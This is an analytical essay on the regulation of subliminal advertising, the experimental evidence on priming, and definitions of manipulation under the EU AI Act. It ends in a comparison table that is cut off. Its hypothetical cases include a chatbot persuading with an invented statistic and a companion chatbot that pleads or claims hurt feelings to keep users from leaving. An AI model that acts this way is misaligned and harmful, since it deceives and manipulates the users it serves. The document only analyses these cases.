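| FCC notice, 1974 | US broadcast licensees | "Subliminal perception" techniques | Implied by the term | The FCC presumes intent to deceive | No, "whether effective or not" |
| EU directives, 1989 onwards | Media companies, through national law | "Subliminal techniques", undefined | Implied by the term | No | No |
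| Australian code, 2004 | Commercial television stations | Messages below or near the threshold of awareness | No, "near" is enough | An attempt | No |
| General US advertising law, as the FTC's lawyer described it in 1981 | Mainly the advertiser | Any unfair or deceptive practice | No | Yes | A significant impact on commerce |

Bermúdez and colleagues count a stimulus as subliminal only if it is strong enough to affect behaviour but too weak to notice. The broadcast bans keep only the second condition. A regulator has to consider whether people could see the message, and sometimes why it was there, but never whether it changed what anyone did. The bans therefore cover many messages that are not subliminal in this sense because they are too faint or too brief to affect anybody.

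Dropping the first condition made the rules much easier to apply. A regulator only needed a recording to show that the flashed word was there, rather than an experiment on that one advertisement, with a comparison group, after the broadcast to show that the word had affected viewers.

### What happened to broadcasters who broke the rules

The best-known American case came in the 2000 presidential campaign, when the Republican National Committee ran a television advertisement attacking Al Gore's prescription drug plan in which the word "rats" appeared for a split second. The advertisement had run for about two weeks before the Gore campaign drew attention to it. Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and John Breaux, asked the FCC to investigate.

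George W. Bush, the Republican candidate, replied that "one frame out of 900" hardly made a conspiracy, according to CBS News' *Dems Rat Out Bush To FCC* (2000). He believed the advertisement's maker, who said he had not intended a subliminal message. American television shows about 30 frames a second, so 900 frames make a standard 30-second commercial. One frame lasts about 1/30 of a second, the limit that FCC engineers had pointed out in 1957.

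The FCC wrote to 217 stations that might have broadcast the advertisement. CBS News' *FCC Launches 'Rats' Hunt* reports that the FCC asked whether station executives had known about the word and, if so, why they had aired the advertisement. These questions fit the 1974 notice, which was about deliberate deception, but were unlikely to catch anyone because the stations had received a finished commercial from a political party. The party said it was already taking the advertisement off the air as planned. The FCC's Enforcement Bureau answered the senators in a letter catalogued as *Honorable Ron Wyden and Honorable John B. Breaux* (2001), and nobody paid a penalty.

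The same frame would have been harder to defend under some of the other wordings. Under the Hong Kong regulations, the designer's intentions would have been irrelevant, and the only question would have been whether 1/30 of a second was long enough for viewers to consciously see the picture. The Australian code requires an attempt, but the regulator has been willing to infer one from the technique.

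Network Ten broadcast the ARIA Music Awards on 28 October 2007. While presenters introduced the nominees, the network flashed the logos of sponsors including KFC, Toyota and Olay for a fraction of a second. The television programme Media Watch called this "subliminal or near-subliminal advertising", but said it was unclear how effective such advertising is. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) received several complaints. According to ScreenHub's *ACMA*, the regulator reviewed the recording at slow speed and frame by frame, and found in October 2008 that the rapid-cut graphics were a technique that attempted to convey information below or near the threshold of awareness. The network received only a warning, according to iTnews' *Channel Ten guilty of subliminal ads* (2008).

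When Media Watch then asked where the line was, ACMA explained that a two-frame flash was prohibited because it was near the threshold, while a three-frame flash was allowed because it was "at or above" it. The programme's presenter, Jonathan Holmes, remarked that ACMA apparently did not consider something at the threshold to be near it, and he showed viewers examples of both lengths, according to iTnews' *ACMA gives green light for more subliminal ads*.

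Australian television runs at 25 frames a second, so one frame, or 40 milliseconds, separates a breach from a lawful advertisement. That threshold does not follow from anything known about perception. Some people can pick out the meaning of pictures shown for 13 milliseconds, and two frames last 80, so many viewers could probably see the logos that ACMA ruled against. If flashed logos influence people at all, the longer, more visible flashes that ACMA permits may well be more effective than the shorter ones it prohibits. But any network can count frames, and after the clarification none could claim to be unaware of the rule.

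Most of the other known cases are stranger and did even less damage. In 1962 an announcer on the American network CBS told a national audience that the credits of *To Tell the Truth* contained subliminal messages. After complaints from viewers and the FCC, the network said the announcement was a hoax. Schiller also mentions a Los Angeles station that flashed "Drive safely" during the news and a station in Wichita, Kansas, that urged a murderer to "Contact the chief". Neither message seems to have worked, and he records no penalty for either station.

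### Why the bans caused so little trouble

The small number of known cases does not prove that hidden messages were rare, because for long periods nobody checked for them. In 1980 the US agency that regulated alcohol advertising proposed to ban subliminal techniques. At a hearing in 1981, Charles Adams of the advertising agencies' trade association said he was confident there was no subliminal advertising, but conceded that he knew of nobody reviewing commercials for it. He argued that an advertiser, its agency, a production house and a television station would all have to conspire, and that so many people could not keep the secret. But the Husker-Du advertisement had aired eight years before the hearing, apparently without any such conspiracy, and only one young man was responsible if the company's explanation was true.

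Still, outsiders could check broadcasts themselves. Media Watch caught Network Ten, and the Gore campaign publicised the word "rats". Both used ordinary broadcasts that anyone could record and play back slowly. In 1981, an advertising source told Schiller it was alarming to think of home audiences freezing the picture on their new video recorders. However, a report prepared for a US senator warned that slow playback reveals a word inserted into single frames but not a very faint image laid over the whole film. Hidden sounds are easier to detect, since an investigator can amplify a recording or slow it down.

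The alcohol hearing also shows how little advertisers had to lose. The brewer Schlitz, the Wine Institute and the distillers' association all endorsed the proposed ban. Most of the other companies and trade groups opposed it, arguing that the technique did not exist or that other rules already covered it. They did not claim to need the technique, which fits Weir's doubt in 1957 that any sensible businessman would pay for it.

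People have found uses for hidden messages, mostly outside broadcasting. Schiller describes a company that charged $4,800 a year for a device that mixed phrases such as "I will not steal" into shops' background music. Warner Brothers acknowledged putting hidden death masks in the film *The Exorcist*. Grady suggests future products such as a dieting device whose imperceptible vibrations make the wearer less hungry. A ban on subliminal techniques in television advertising does not stop any of these. The British regulator was prepared to make an exception for broadcasters who had a respectable reason to show a hidden message, as in a science programme about perception.

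Complying with the bans was also easy. A network that wants its sponsors' logos in an awards show can show them openly, which the sponsors would presumably prefer. After ACMA's clarification, Network Ten could have made its flashes lawful by adding one frame to each.

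## Whether subliminal messages change what people choose

Regulators banned subliminal messages without finding out whether they worked. Psychologists have been testing them ever since, and their experiments support at most a small, short-lived effect on choices that people were already inclined to make, such as taking a particular drink when thirsty. There is no good evidence that a subliminal message has changed a consequential choice, such as a vote or an expensive purchase.

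### Self-help tapes with swapped labels

The makers of subliminal self-help tapes claimed that suggestions hidden under music would improve memory or self-esteem. Satisfied customers didn't prove that the tapes worked, because expecting a better memory could by itself make people feel sharper, or make them notice the times they remember something and overlook the times they forget.

*Double-Blind Tests of Subliminal Self-Help Audiotapes* (1991), by the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues, separated the effect of a subliminal message from the effect of expecting it to work. In the study, 237 people who wanted a better memory or higher self-esteem used commercial tapes for about a month, as the manufacturers recommended. According to Scientific American, half of the tapes carried the wrong label, so some people who thought they had a memory tape were hearing suggestions about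 self-esteem, and vice versa. The trial was double-blind, so neither the listeners nor the researchers who dealt with them knew which labels were wrong.

Swapping the labels creates four groups. People whose tapes have the same label expect the same benefit, so if those who hear memory suggestions remember more than those who hear self-esteem suggestions, the hidden message must be the cause. People whose tapes have the same contents but different labels receive the same message, so any difference between them comes from the label.

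The hidden suggestions had none of the effects the manufacturers claimed. Listeners improved in memory and self-esteem whichever tape they had used, and more than a third believed they had improved in the area named on the label. The researchers attributed the general improvement to a placebo effect, although people also tend to do better the second time they take a test. *Subliminal Messages for Increasing Self-Esteem* describes a later experiment in which people who heard only music, but thought it contained hidden messages, did as well as those who received the messages.

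These trials are strong evidence against the tapes but weaker evidence against subliminal influence in general, because the suggestions may have been too faint to reach the objective threshold. Epley, Savitsky and Kachelski (1999), in *What Every Skeptic Should Know About Subliminal Persuasion*, say research has convincingly shown that the tapes, backward messages in recorded music and words hidden in pictures do not work, and they treat these separately from methods with better evidence. In the 1980s, courts dismissed lawsuits from parents who blamed backward messages in Ozzy Osbourne's songs for their children's suicides, because there was too little evidence that the technique worked. Most later experiments have used words or logos flashed on a screen.

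### The average of 23 results

*A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising* (Trappey, 1996) combined 23 results from nine articles into one average, giving more weight to larger experiments. In these experiments, people chose products, ranked them or said what they would buy. Earlier reviews had summarised the research in words, and five of the nine leading ones concluded that subliminal advertising did not work, while four concluded that it did.

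The figure most often quoted from Trappey is a correlation of *r* = 0.0585, which other writers round to 0.059 or 0.06. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in people's choices that receiving a hidden message would account for, which is about 0.0034, or a third of 1%. If choices were evenly split overall, the same correlation would mean that about 53% of the people who received the message chose the product, compared with 47% of those who did not.

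The six-point gap may not exist, but if it does, it could matter. Trappey compares it with the effect of aspirin on heart attacks, for which the correlation is only 0.03, and a drinks company would pay a great deal to win six more customers in every hundred.

Trappey's average for all 23 results was *d* = 0.0045. Here *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group, and anything below 0.2 counts as small. An effect of that size would be a gap of about a fifth of a percentage point in an evenly split choice, and the margin of error includes zero. The results varied more than chance would explain, so Trappey removed the two biggest outliers. Both came from a 1987 experiment in which hidden sexual images seemed to make people like advertisements for a beer and a cheese less. Without them the average rose to *d* = 0.117, equivalent to *r* = 0.0585.

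Removing awkward results after seeing them is risky, especially when they all point the same way. Trappey concluded that subliminal advertising has little influence on choice whether or not these two results are included. But later publications tend to repeat the higher figure. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* does so, as does *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?*, a 2026 Replication Index commentary by a critic of priming research.

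Neither average is very reliable. The 23 results supposedly cover 3,565 people, but Trappey seems to have counted many of them more than once. The total includes an experiment with 425 people four times and one with 106 people ten times, so there may have been only about 1,300 separate participants. Trappey also marks one result of −0.29 as significant support for subliminal advertising, although a negative number should mean that the message backfired. If the minus sign is a mistake, the average for all 23 results would be about 0.06. The analysis also combines tests of words flashed on a screen with tests of sexual images hidden in magazine advertisements, the technique that Key claimed to have found in the ice cubes.

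### Thirst, tiredness and habit

In the early 2000s, psychologists began to report positive results and an explanation for the earlier failures. They suggested that a hidden word could bring an idea to mind, but would affect behaviour only if the person already wanted something related to that idea. In a 2001 experiment that Scientific American describes, students who had unknowingly been exposed to the words "cola" and "drink" were more likely to ask for a drink, but no more likely to ask for cola.

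Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002), in *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, asked 81 students not to eat or drink for three hours before the experiment. After the students tasted cookies, half of them could drink as much water as they liked. All the students then did a computer word task while the researchers flashed either "thirst" and "dry" or two neutral words for 16 milliseconds at a time, covering each word with a row of x's. Afterward, the students sampled two very sweet drinks. Those shown the thirst words drank more.

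The difference was clear among the thirsty students and absent among those who had drunk water. However, the direct test of whether the words affected one group more than the other was not significant (*p* = 0.15; chance alone would produce a contrast at least that large about 15% of the time). The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that thirst is necessary for the effect.

In a second experiment, 35 thirsty students looked at advertisements for two invented sports drinks, one described as thirst-quenching and the other as restoring electrolytes. They then divided nine discount coupons between the two. Of the students who had received the thirst words, 76% took more coupons for the thirst-quenching drink, compared with 42% of the others. When Strahan and colleagues pooled these results with those of two follow-up studies, the figures were 70% and 50%.

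The hidden words did not name either drink. Students learned about the drinks from advertisements they could read, and the words apparently made thirst a more important reason for choosing between them. The effect was about the same when students could read the words. In one follow-up, 66% of students shown the thirst words for 300 milliseconds, long enough to read, preferred the thirst-quenching drink, compared with 64% of those shown them subliminally. Strahan and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether people realise that a word is influencing them and can resist it, not on whether they saw it.

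In *Beyond Vicary's fantasies*, Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) flashed the name of an iced tea brand, "Lipton Ice", for 23 milliseconds at a time while people did a task on a screen. A control group was shown the meaningless "Npeic Tol". Everyone then chose between Lipton Ice and mineral water. In the second of two experiments, the researchers made half the participants thirsty by giving them something salty.

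Wolfgang Stroebe, one of the researchers, reports in Scientific American that in the second experiment, more than 80% of thirsty people who received the brand name chose Lipton Ice, compared with 30% of those who did not. Among people who were not thirsty, the figures were about 50% and 20%. The researchers concluded that the message worked only on thirsty people, but the gap of about 30 points among the others fits that conclusion poorly.

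An effect of fifty points is also surprisingly large for a word that nobody noticed. It is more than eight times the gap implied by Trappey's higher figure, and several times the rise in petition signatures that conversations with an AI system have produced. Effects this large often shrink when other laboratories repeat the experiment.

In 2011 Thijs Verwijmeren, Karremans, Stroebe and another colleague found that the flashes influenced thirsty people who liked Lipton Ice but did not drink it regularly, but not those who already called it their favourite. Stroebe thinks this could explain why earlier experiments with Coca-Cola failed. Most participants in those experiments were students, and Coke was already the favourite drink of many of them.

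Bermeitinger, Goelz and colleagues (2009), in *The hidden persuaders break into the tired brain*, tested tiredness instead of thirst and measured what people consumed. They had 64 participants, mostly young adults, play a computer game while the logo of one of two invented brands of dextrose (glucose) pills flashed on the screen. The logo appeared 24 times in each two-minute round, for 10 milliseconds each time. Between rounds, players could help themselves to pills from two bowls, each marked with one of the logos. Tired players ate more of the brand whose logo had been flashed during the game, while players who were not tired ate about the same amount of each.

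Each logo was the hidden one for half the players, so a more attractive design cannot explain the result. But the players rated their own tiredness, and the researchers did not randomly decide who would be tired. As Bermeitinger and colleagues acknowledge, tired people might be more open to any hidden stimulus, not just one related to what they need. The pills were also free and within reach, so the players gave up nothing by choosing one brand over the other.

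Emotional images may work in a similar way. Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005) found that hidden pictures of smiling faces made thirsty people pour and drink more, while frowning faces made them pour and drink less. Participants reported no change in how they felt.

A warning seems to weaken these effects. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, Verwijmeren and colleagues flashed the name of 7-Up or Nestea for 17 milliseconds to some of 173 students, then asked them which drink they would choose. Half of the students shown a brand name were warned beforehand that this would happen and could affect their behaviour. The flashes influenced thirsty students who had no warning, but *Warning* (2013) reports a weaker effect in those who were warned. If this is right, Vicary's proposal that broadcasters announce hidden messages before each programme would have made his product less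 effective. It could also help explain why the CBC's publicly announced "Phone now" test failed.

### More realistic settings and longer delays

Smarandescu and Shimp (2015), in *Drink coca-cola, eat popcorn, and choose powerade*, ran three studies to test whether the effect would survive in more realistic market conditions. In the first, a hidden brand name made thirsty people more likely to say they would buy a less popular drink instead of the market leader. In the second, it also affected what thirsty people chose in a simulated shop. The effect disappeared in the third study, which had the same structure as the second but put 15 minutes between the message and the choice, and few television viewers are in a shop that soon after seeing an advertisement.

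The BBC tried the Lipton experiment on the audience at a recording of a radio science programme and published the results in 2015. As Marsden recounts in *Kingsman*, everyone ate a bag of crisps to make them thirsty and watched a clip from the television drama *Spooks*. For a randomly chosen half, the word "Lipton" flashed for 10 milliseconds every five seconds. Afterwards, 46% of that half chose Lipton tea over water, compared with 37% of the rest.

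Marsden calls this a 24% increase and says the test worked "sort of". The increase is nine percentage points, and only 98 people took part. If the two groups were the same size, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 19 points, so the result is compatible with a large effect, no effect or a moderate effect in the opposite direction. The BBC also found no significant effect after it excluded people with strong feelings for or against Lipton. The message should have worked best on the people who remained, because Verwijmeren's habit experiment suggests that people with a firm favourite are hard to influence.

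Most experiments in this field are far too small to detect an effect as small as Trappey's higher figure implies. An experiment would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 47% to 53%. Smaller experiments can still produce statistically significant results, but usually only when chance makes the effect look much larger than it is. If journals prefer to publish such results, the published record will exaggerate the effect.

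Experiments with hidden words suggest that subliminal influence fades quickly. Greenwald, Draine and Abrams (1996), in *Three Cognitive Markers of Unconscious Semantic Activation*, found that a hidden word reliably affected how people judged the meaning of the next word, but only if that word followed within about a tenth of a second. They detected no effect on the following trial. *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996), the University of Washington's announcement of the finding, reports Greenwald's view that unconscious cognition is "a pretty dumb but fast processor". For Vicary's messages to increase popcorn sales, their influence would have had to last much longer, until customers had walked from their seats to the counter.

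Other researchers have reported longer effects. In *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, a hidden McDonald's logo affected how people categorised the brand's name more than five seconds later, 50 times as long as Greenwald's limit. However, categorising a word differs from choosing a meal. In *Study*, Shemanski (2017) describes an experiment in which hidden messages seemed to influence decisions up to 25 minutes later. This conflicts with Smarandescu and Shimp's third study, although the tasks may have been too different to compare directly.

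Stroebe, who believes the effect is real, thinks that to work, a hidden message would have to be short, come close to the time of the decision, and relate to something the person already intends to do or does habitually. He doubts that subliminal television advertisements could change what people buy on a weekly shopping trip days later. The effect of a message about an election would usually have to last at least as long, and it would have to compete with everything else the voter knows about the candidates.

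### Proving that nobody noticed

If some participants in the drink experiments glimpsed the brand name, their choices may show only that ordinary advertising works. Researchers therefore check whether people could see the message, but the checks vary in quality.

Karremans and colleagues asked a separate group of people to report the hidden word. As Bermeitinger and colleagues note, 23 milliseconds is quite long for a hidden word, and in other studies some people could detect words shown for 17 milliseconds. Someone who half-sees "Lipton" might also recognise it from two options without being able to name it. Strahan and colleagues used a more sensitive test, asking a separate group of 46 people to pick the hidden word from four. They chose the thirst words 24.6% of the time when these had appeared and 26.1% when they had not, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. But people's thresholds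 vary widely, so a test on one group cannot show that nobody in another group saw the words.

After the game, Bermeitinger and colleagues tested their own participants by having each one watch 50 short sequences and choose which of the two logos had appeared. The average score was 0.47, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. This check is the best of the three. Researchers can also ask people how clearly they saw a stimulus or how confident they are in their answers, as Doyen (2016) explains, but Eriksen's objection applies to such reports.

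Many researchers test whether participants can see the stimulus and then analyse only those who did no better than chance. David Shanks, a psychologist at University College London, has argued that this can create false evidence of unconscious influence through regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to fall closer to the average on a second test.

In an invented example, 100 people can each see a hidden word slightly, so they pick it correctly 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A researcher gives each person 20 trials, and about 24 people are unlucky and get ten or fewer right. The researcher keeps only these 24, classifies them as unaware and finds that the word influenced them. But they can see the word as well as everyone else and would average 60% on a second test, so their partial awareness could explain the whole effect.

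Keeping everyone in the analysis avoids this mistake but does not make a poor visibility test reliable. In *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025), including Shanks, reviewed experiments on whether hidden words influence how people process grammar. Researchers in that field treat priming as unconscious if people's average ability to see the words is not significantly above zero and those who see them better do not show more priming. Both results can also occur because the visibility test has too few participants or gives inconsistent scores. The review does not cover shopping choices, but experiments on hidden brands depend on similar tests.

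Greenwald, Klinger and Schuh (1995), in *Activation by Marginally Perceptible ("Subliminal") Stimuli*, used regression, which fits a line to data, to test for priming by words people could not see. Across 20 experiments with 2,026 people, they related the amount of priming to how well people could identify the hidden words. If the line predicts some priming where visibility is zero, the priming does not seem to depend on seeing the word. But random errors in the visibility scores flatten the line, which can raise its value at zero and create the appearance of unconscious priming.

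Visibility tests can also be too strict. *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception* reports evidence that unconscious processing can help people guess correctly. Someone might therefore score above chance without consciously seeing anything, and a researcher who excludes them could underestimate unconscious influence. The paper recommends asking people to rate what they saw on a scale with several levels.

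*Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing* reanalysed 26 null results from eight studies, most of them on reaction times, and found that opposite effects in different people did not explain them. This is evidence against a possible argument for unconscious influence, that an average of zero hides real effects because a message pushes some people towards a choice and others away from it.

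### The failed replications in priming research

The drink experiments were part of a wider enthusiasm for priming. Strahan and colleagues cited a 1996 paper by John Bargh and colleagues in which hidden photographs of Black faces made participants react with more hostility to an annoying request. In the paper's most famous experiment, people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly afterwards. They could see the words, so the experiment was not subliminal by either threshold, but it seemed to show that an unnoticed association could control a physical action.

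In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the walking experiment with more people and automated timing, but did not reproduce the effect in their first experiment. The same year, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who generally believed in the research, wrote an open letter to Bargh and others warning of "a train wreck". According to Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming*, he worried about fraud, failed replications and unpublished negative results. In 2019 the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers said that none of the priming studies in the relevant part of Kahneman's book had replicated so far.

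The evidence for the walking effect was weak before Doyen's experiment. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) counts 15 tests in eight articles up to 2012. From these, it calculates that a new study could plausibly have found anything from a slight effect in the opposite direction (−0.1) to a very large one in the expected direction (+1.0), so a failure to replicate was always possible. Most of the later preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their methods and analysis in advance, also failed to replicate the effect.

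Replication Index also explains how the literature could look successful for so long. Researchers who did not find the original effect often reported that they had discovered a moderator, a condition that determines when the effect appears. If a prime worked on one kind of person but not another, they counted this as a new finding about people rather than a failure to replicate.

The drink experiments have also accumulated conditions for an effect. Participants must be thirsty, like the brand without drinking it habitually, have had no warning, and choose soon after the message. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* adds an appetite for excitement as another factor. Each condition is plausible, and a weak but real effect probably would depend on circumstances. But a long list also lets researchers explain almost any failure to find an effect. A fairer test is to choose the most favourable condition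 in advance and run the experiment again.

*Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?*, a 2024 conference poster by Huestegge, reports a similar test. In the first experiment, 230 participants, some thirsty and some not, were primed with either a well-known drink brand's name or a similar meaningless word. Some of the results hinted that the brand name had an effect. The second experiment made all 146 participants as thirsty as possible, which should have produced the effect if it was real, but the brand name made no difference to what they chose. With about 73 people in each group, this experiment could easily have missed a shift of six points, but it would probably have detected one anywhere near the 50 points that Karremans and colleagues found.

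## How to define influence that bypasses deliberation

A law against hidden words alone would ban a technique whose effect is small and short-lived at best, and would leave almost every other form of influence untouched. A broader law needs a definition of bypassing deliberation that also applies to messages people can see, and nobody has found one that everyone accepts. Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophers still lack a broad theory of what manipulation is and when it is wrong. Coercion and rational persuasion are fairly easy to recognise, but much influence is neither, such as slow music in a supermarket. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether all such influence is manipulation.

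### Unnoticed stimuli and unnoticed influence

Under the narrowest test, which Bermúdez and colleagues call the narrow definition, a technique is subliminal only if it is meant to change what people do through a stimulus they do not notice. They mention a hypothetical example from the European Commission's briefings on the AI Act, in which an inaudible sound in a lorry's cab pushes the driver to keep driving for longer than is healthy and safe.

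Uber has tried to keep its drivers working with plainly visible messages, such as "You are $6 away from making $40 in net earnings". The $40 target was arbitrary, but it made logging off feel like a loss. The message could keep a driver on the road as long as the sound could, with the same risk of an accident, but the narrow definition covers only the sound.

Bermúdez and colleagues therefore propose a broad definition. A technique is subliminal if it aims to influence a person's behaviour in ways that are likely to leave the person unaware of any of these:

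1. the attempt to influence them
2. how the influence works
3. its effects on their decisions, or on how they form values and beliefs

Being unaware of only one of these is enough. In one experiment the paper cites, extroverts saw a retailer's make-up advertisement with the slogan "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", while introverts saw one with "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Viewers know that this is an advertisement, and may even know that it makes them want the make-up, but probably don't know that someone matched the slogan to their personality. The paper is not quite consistent on this point, because just before the definition it says that a visible stimulus counts if its methods *and* its effects are unconscious. But the make-up advertisement qualifies only if one kind of unawareness is enough, so that is presumably the intended meaning.

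They focus on awareness because people can try to correct an action that conflicts with their values only if they notice the conflict, though they may still fail to correct it.

The paper turns the definition into a procedure for designers. A designer first considers whether the system influences human decisions in predictable ways. If it does not, as with software that compresses images, the procedure ends. If it does, the designer checks whether the system tends to produce any of the three kinds of unawareness. If so, the designer considers whether the system distorts behaviour, meaning that it significantly reduces people's ability to form their own values and beliefs or to act on them. If it does, the designer assesses whether the distortion puts users or anyone else at greater risk of harm. Even if the system does not seem to distort behaviour, the designer should keep monitoring it,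 because its effects may change as people use it. Bermúdez and colleagues leave the details of the risk assessment and the monitoring to later work.

The paper discloses funding from Huawei Technologies, which makes AI products and so has an interest in how regulators read the ban. Such a company would not obviously want the broad definition, which would subject more systems to checks. But the paper assures companies that they may use as many subliminal techniques as they like, provided the techniques don't distort behaviour in potentially harmful ways. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) also recommended the broad definition to lawmakers. The European Commission has since explained the term in its own words in the Guidelines, its non-binding 2025 guidance on the Act's prohibitions.

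### Hidden influence that exploits a weakness

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of digital technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Under this definition, hidden influence counts as manipulation only if it also exploits a weakness, such as a tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily.

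They also define "covertly" strictly. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) quotes them as saying that the person is unaware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. This excludes influences that people just don't bother to think about. A shopper who wonders why a supermarket plays slow music can make a good guess, but someone who wonders why one news article appears above another in search results usually has no way to find out.

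Klenk rejects the idea that manipulation has to be hidden. He borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice plans a holiday in New York and her father, who thinks the city is too dangerous, keeps telling her that he and her mother will be "sick with fear". She feels so guilty that she cancels. The guilt trip is not hidden, but most people would still call it manipulative. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that it was not manipulation, because either Janice could have resisted the pressure and made the decision herself, for a bad reason, or she could not and her father coerced her.

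That reply is tenable, though it stretches the word "coerced" a long way. Klenk's more damaging objection is that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Suppose a car salesman tries to exploit a buyer's pride by asking what the buyer's colleagues will think of the car. If the buyer sees through this, then on the hidden-influence view no manipulation took place, even though the salesman would have done the same with a more gullible customer. Klenk worries that governments would conclude from this view that they should educate the public instead of restricting the manipulators.

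A law could avoid this problem by covering attempts to hide an influence, whether or not they succeed. The FCC did something similar in 1974 when it objected to subliminal messages "whether effective or not". Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues explicitly reject this change to their definition, but a regulator could adopt it anyway.

### Too little reflection

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an attempt to influence people's choices more manipulative the more it fails to "sufficiently engage or appeal to their capacity for reflection and deliberation". He also requires manipulation to be intentional, so cold weather that changes people's plans doesn't manipulate them.

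Without the word "sufficiently", the definition would cover far too much. It would include a friend who describes a plan in a cheerful voice and a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by describing the lives of particular couples, because neither appeals only to reflection. Sunstein adds the word to suggest that a manipulator has tricked people, or at least not given their judgement a fair chance. A common sign of manipulation is that people justifiably feel betrayed when they find out what happened. But the standard is meant to be objective, so people can be manipulated without feeling betrayed.

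Under this test, telling people about an influence does not necessarily make it acceptable. Sunstein thinks that if a cinema announced, "This movie contains subliminal advertising", the audience could still fairly object. They would know the film contained hidden messages, but they could not weigh any of them as it appeared.

Sunstein has since revised his views. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, he doubts that any one definition covers everything and offers two quite different ones. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he describes manipulation as trickery that does not respect people as "capable of reflective and deliberative choice". As an example, he tells the interviewer that if people don't like his book, "I'll be so sad and dispirited" that he doesn't know how he, with two children and two dogs, will cope. He then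 points out that he has just engaged in manipulation. Many listeners would have seen what he was doing, so the example fits his point about respect better than his point about trickery.

### Influence that people cannot resist

These definitions all concern what people notice or think about, but the last test is whether they can control or resist the influence. Bermúdez and colleagues quote a recital (a non-binding passage that explains a law's purpose) from a 2022 draft of the AI Act. The recital describes techniques that impair people's free choice in ways they are not conscious of, "or even if aware not able to control or resist".

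Bermúdez and colleagues fit this into their broad definition. They suggest that such people know something is influencing them but not how it works or what it does to them, which makes the influence harder to control. But the more natural reading is that some people know all of this and still can't help themselves. A lonely user may understand that a company designed a companion chatbot to plead with people who try to leave, and still be unable to close the app. More information would not help that user, so this reading needs its own test.

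The difficulty is deciding how strong an influence must be to count. Taken literally, the test would cover almost nothing, because hardly any message makes it impossible to act differently. The few that do would be hard to distinguish from coercion. A looser version, covering anything people find hard to resist, would include the smell of a bakery. Lawmakers could choose a standard in between, but they would have to decide how much self-control to expect of people, and whether to expect less of children or people with an addiction.

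### Manipulation that does not bypass reasoning

Some philosophers deny that manipulation has to bypass reasoning. Noggle, in *Manipulation*, defines it as influence that works by introducing a mistake into a person's mental states or processes. The mistake might be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or a failure to act on one's own better judgement. On this definition, a person can be manipulated through a false premise that a manipulator has supplied, even if they reason carefully from it.

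Klenk looks at the manipulator instead. On his account, M aims to manipulate S if and only if two conditions hold:

1. M aims for S to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about.
2. M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons S may have to do, think or feel it.

Klenk calls this "careless influence". M is careless about the method, but may care a great deal about S. A parent who has excellent reasons for wanting a child to eat vegetables, but uses whatever trick works, meets both conditions. Klenk suspects that manipulating young children in this way is often permissible. Like Sunstein, he wants to identify manipulation first and then judge whether it was wrong, although in ordinary use the word usually implies that it was.

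Klenk's test often gives the same result as Sunstein's, but not always. If someone shouts "Duck!" as a ball flies towards a friend's head, the friend has no time to reflect. The shout is not careless in Klenk's sense, because it is meant to alert the friend to a good reason for ducking. Sunstein could avoid calling it manipulation only by saying that very little reflection is sufficient when a ball is coming.

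Companies that optimise messages automatically can easily meet Klenk's conditions. A company might tell a chatbot to be as persuasive as possible, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their basic instruction to models, and then keep whichever version changes the most minds. Some of the messages it keeps may give people excellent reasons, but the company would have used them even if they hadn't.

### Eight cases

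These tests are easiest to tell apart when applied to the same eight cases. In each, someone intends the influence and it works.

- A film contains a brand name that flashes too briefly for the audience to notice.
- A shop plays slow music to make customers stay longer.
- A city gives households green electricity unless they opt out, which is easy to do.
- A government puts a frightening picture of a diseased lung on cigarette packets.
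- A search engine moves articles that favour one candidate to the top of its results without telling anyone.
- A campaign's software tries hundreds of true arguments on voters and sends everyone else the one that worked best.
- A chatbot whose operator wants only to persuade gives a well-written argument based on an invented statistic, and the user thinks it over carefully before accepting it.
- A companion chatbot says it is hurt when its user wants to leave.

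"Yes" means that the case counts as bypassing deliberation, or as manipulation, under that test.

| Case | Unnoticed stimulus | Unaware of attempt, method or effect | Hidden and exploits a weakness | Too little reflection | Irresistible even if aware | Causes a mistake | Careless about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flashed word | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
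| Shop music | No | Yes | Probably not | Mildly | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Default option | No | Yes | No | No | No | For some people | If the city relies on inertia |
| Graphic health warning | No | Possibly | No | Depends on whether it improves understanding | Probably not | Not if the fear fits the risk | Depends on why the government chose it |
| Reordered search results | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
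| True argument picked by testing | No | Yes | Only if it exploits a weakness | Usually not | No | Usually not | Yes |
| False but fluent argument | No | Arguably | Arguably | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
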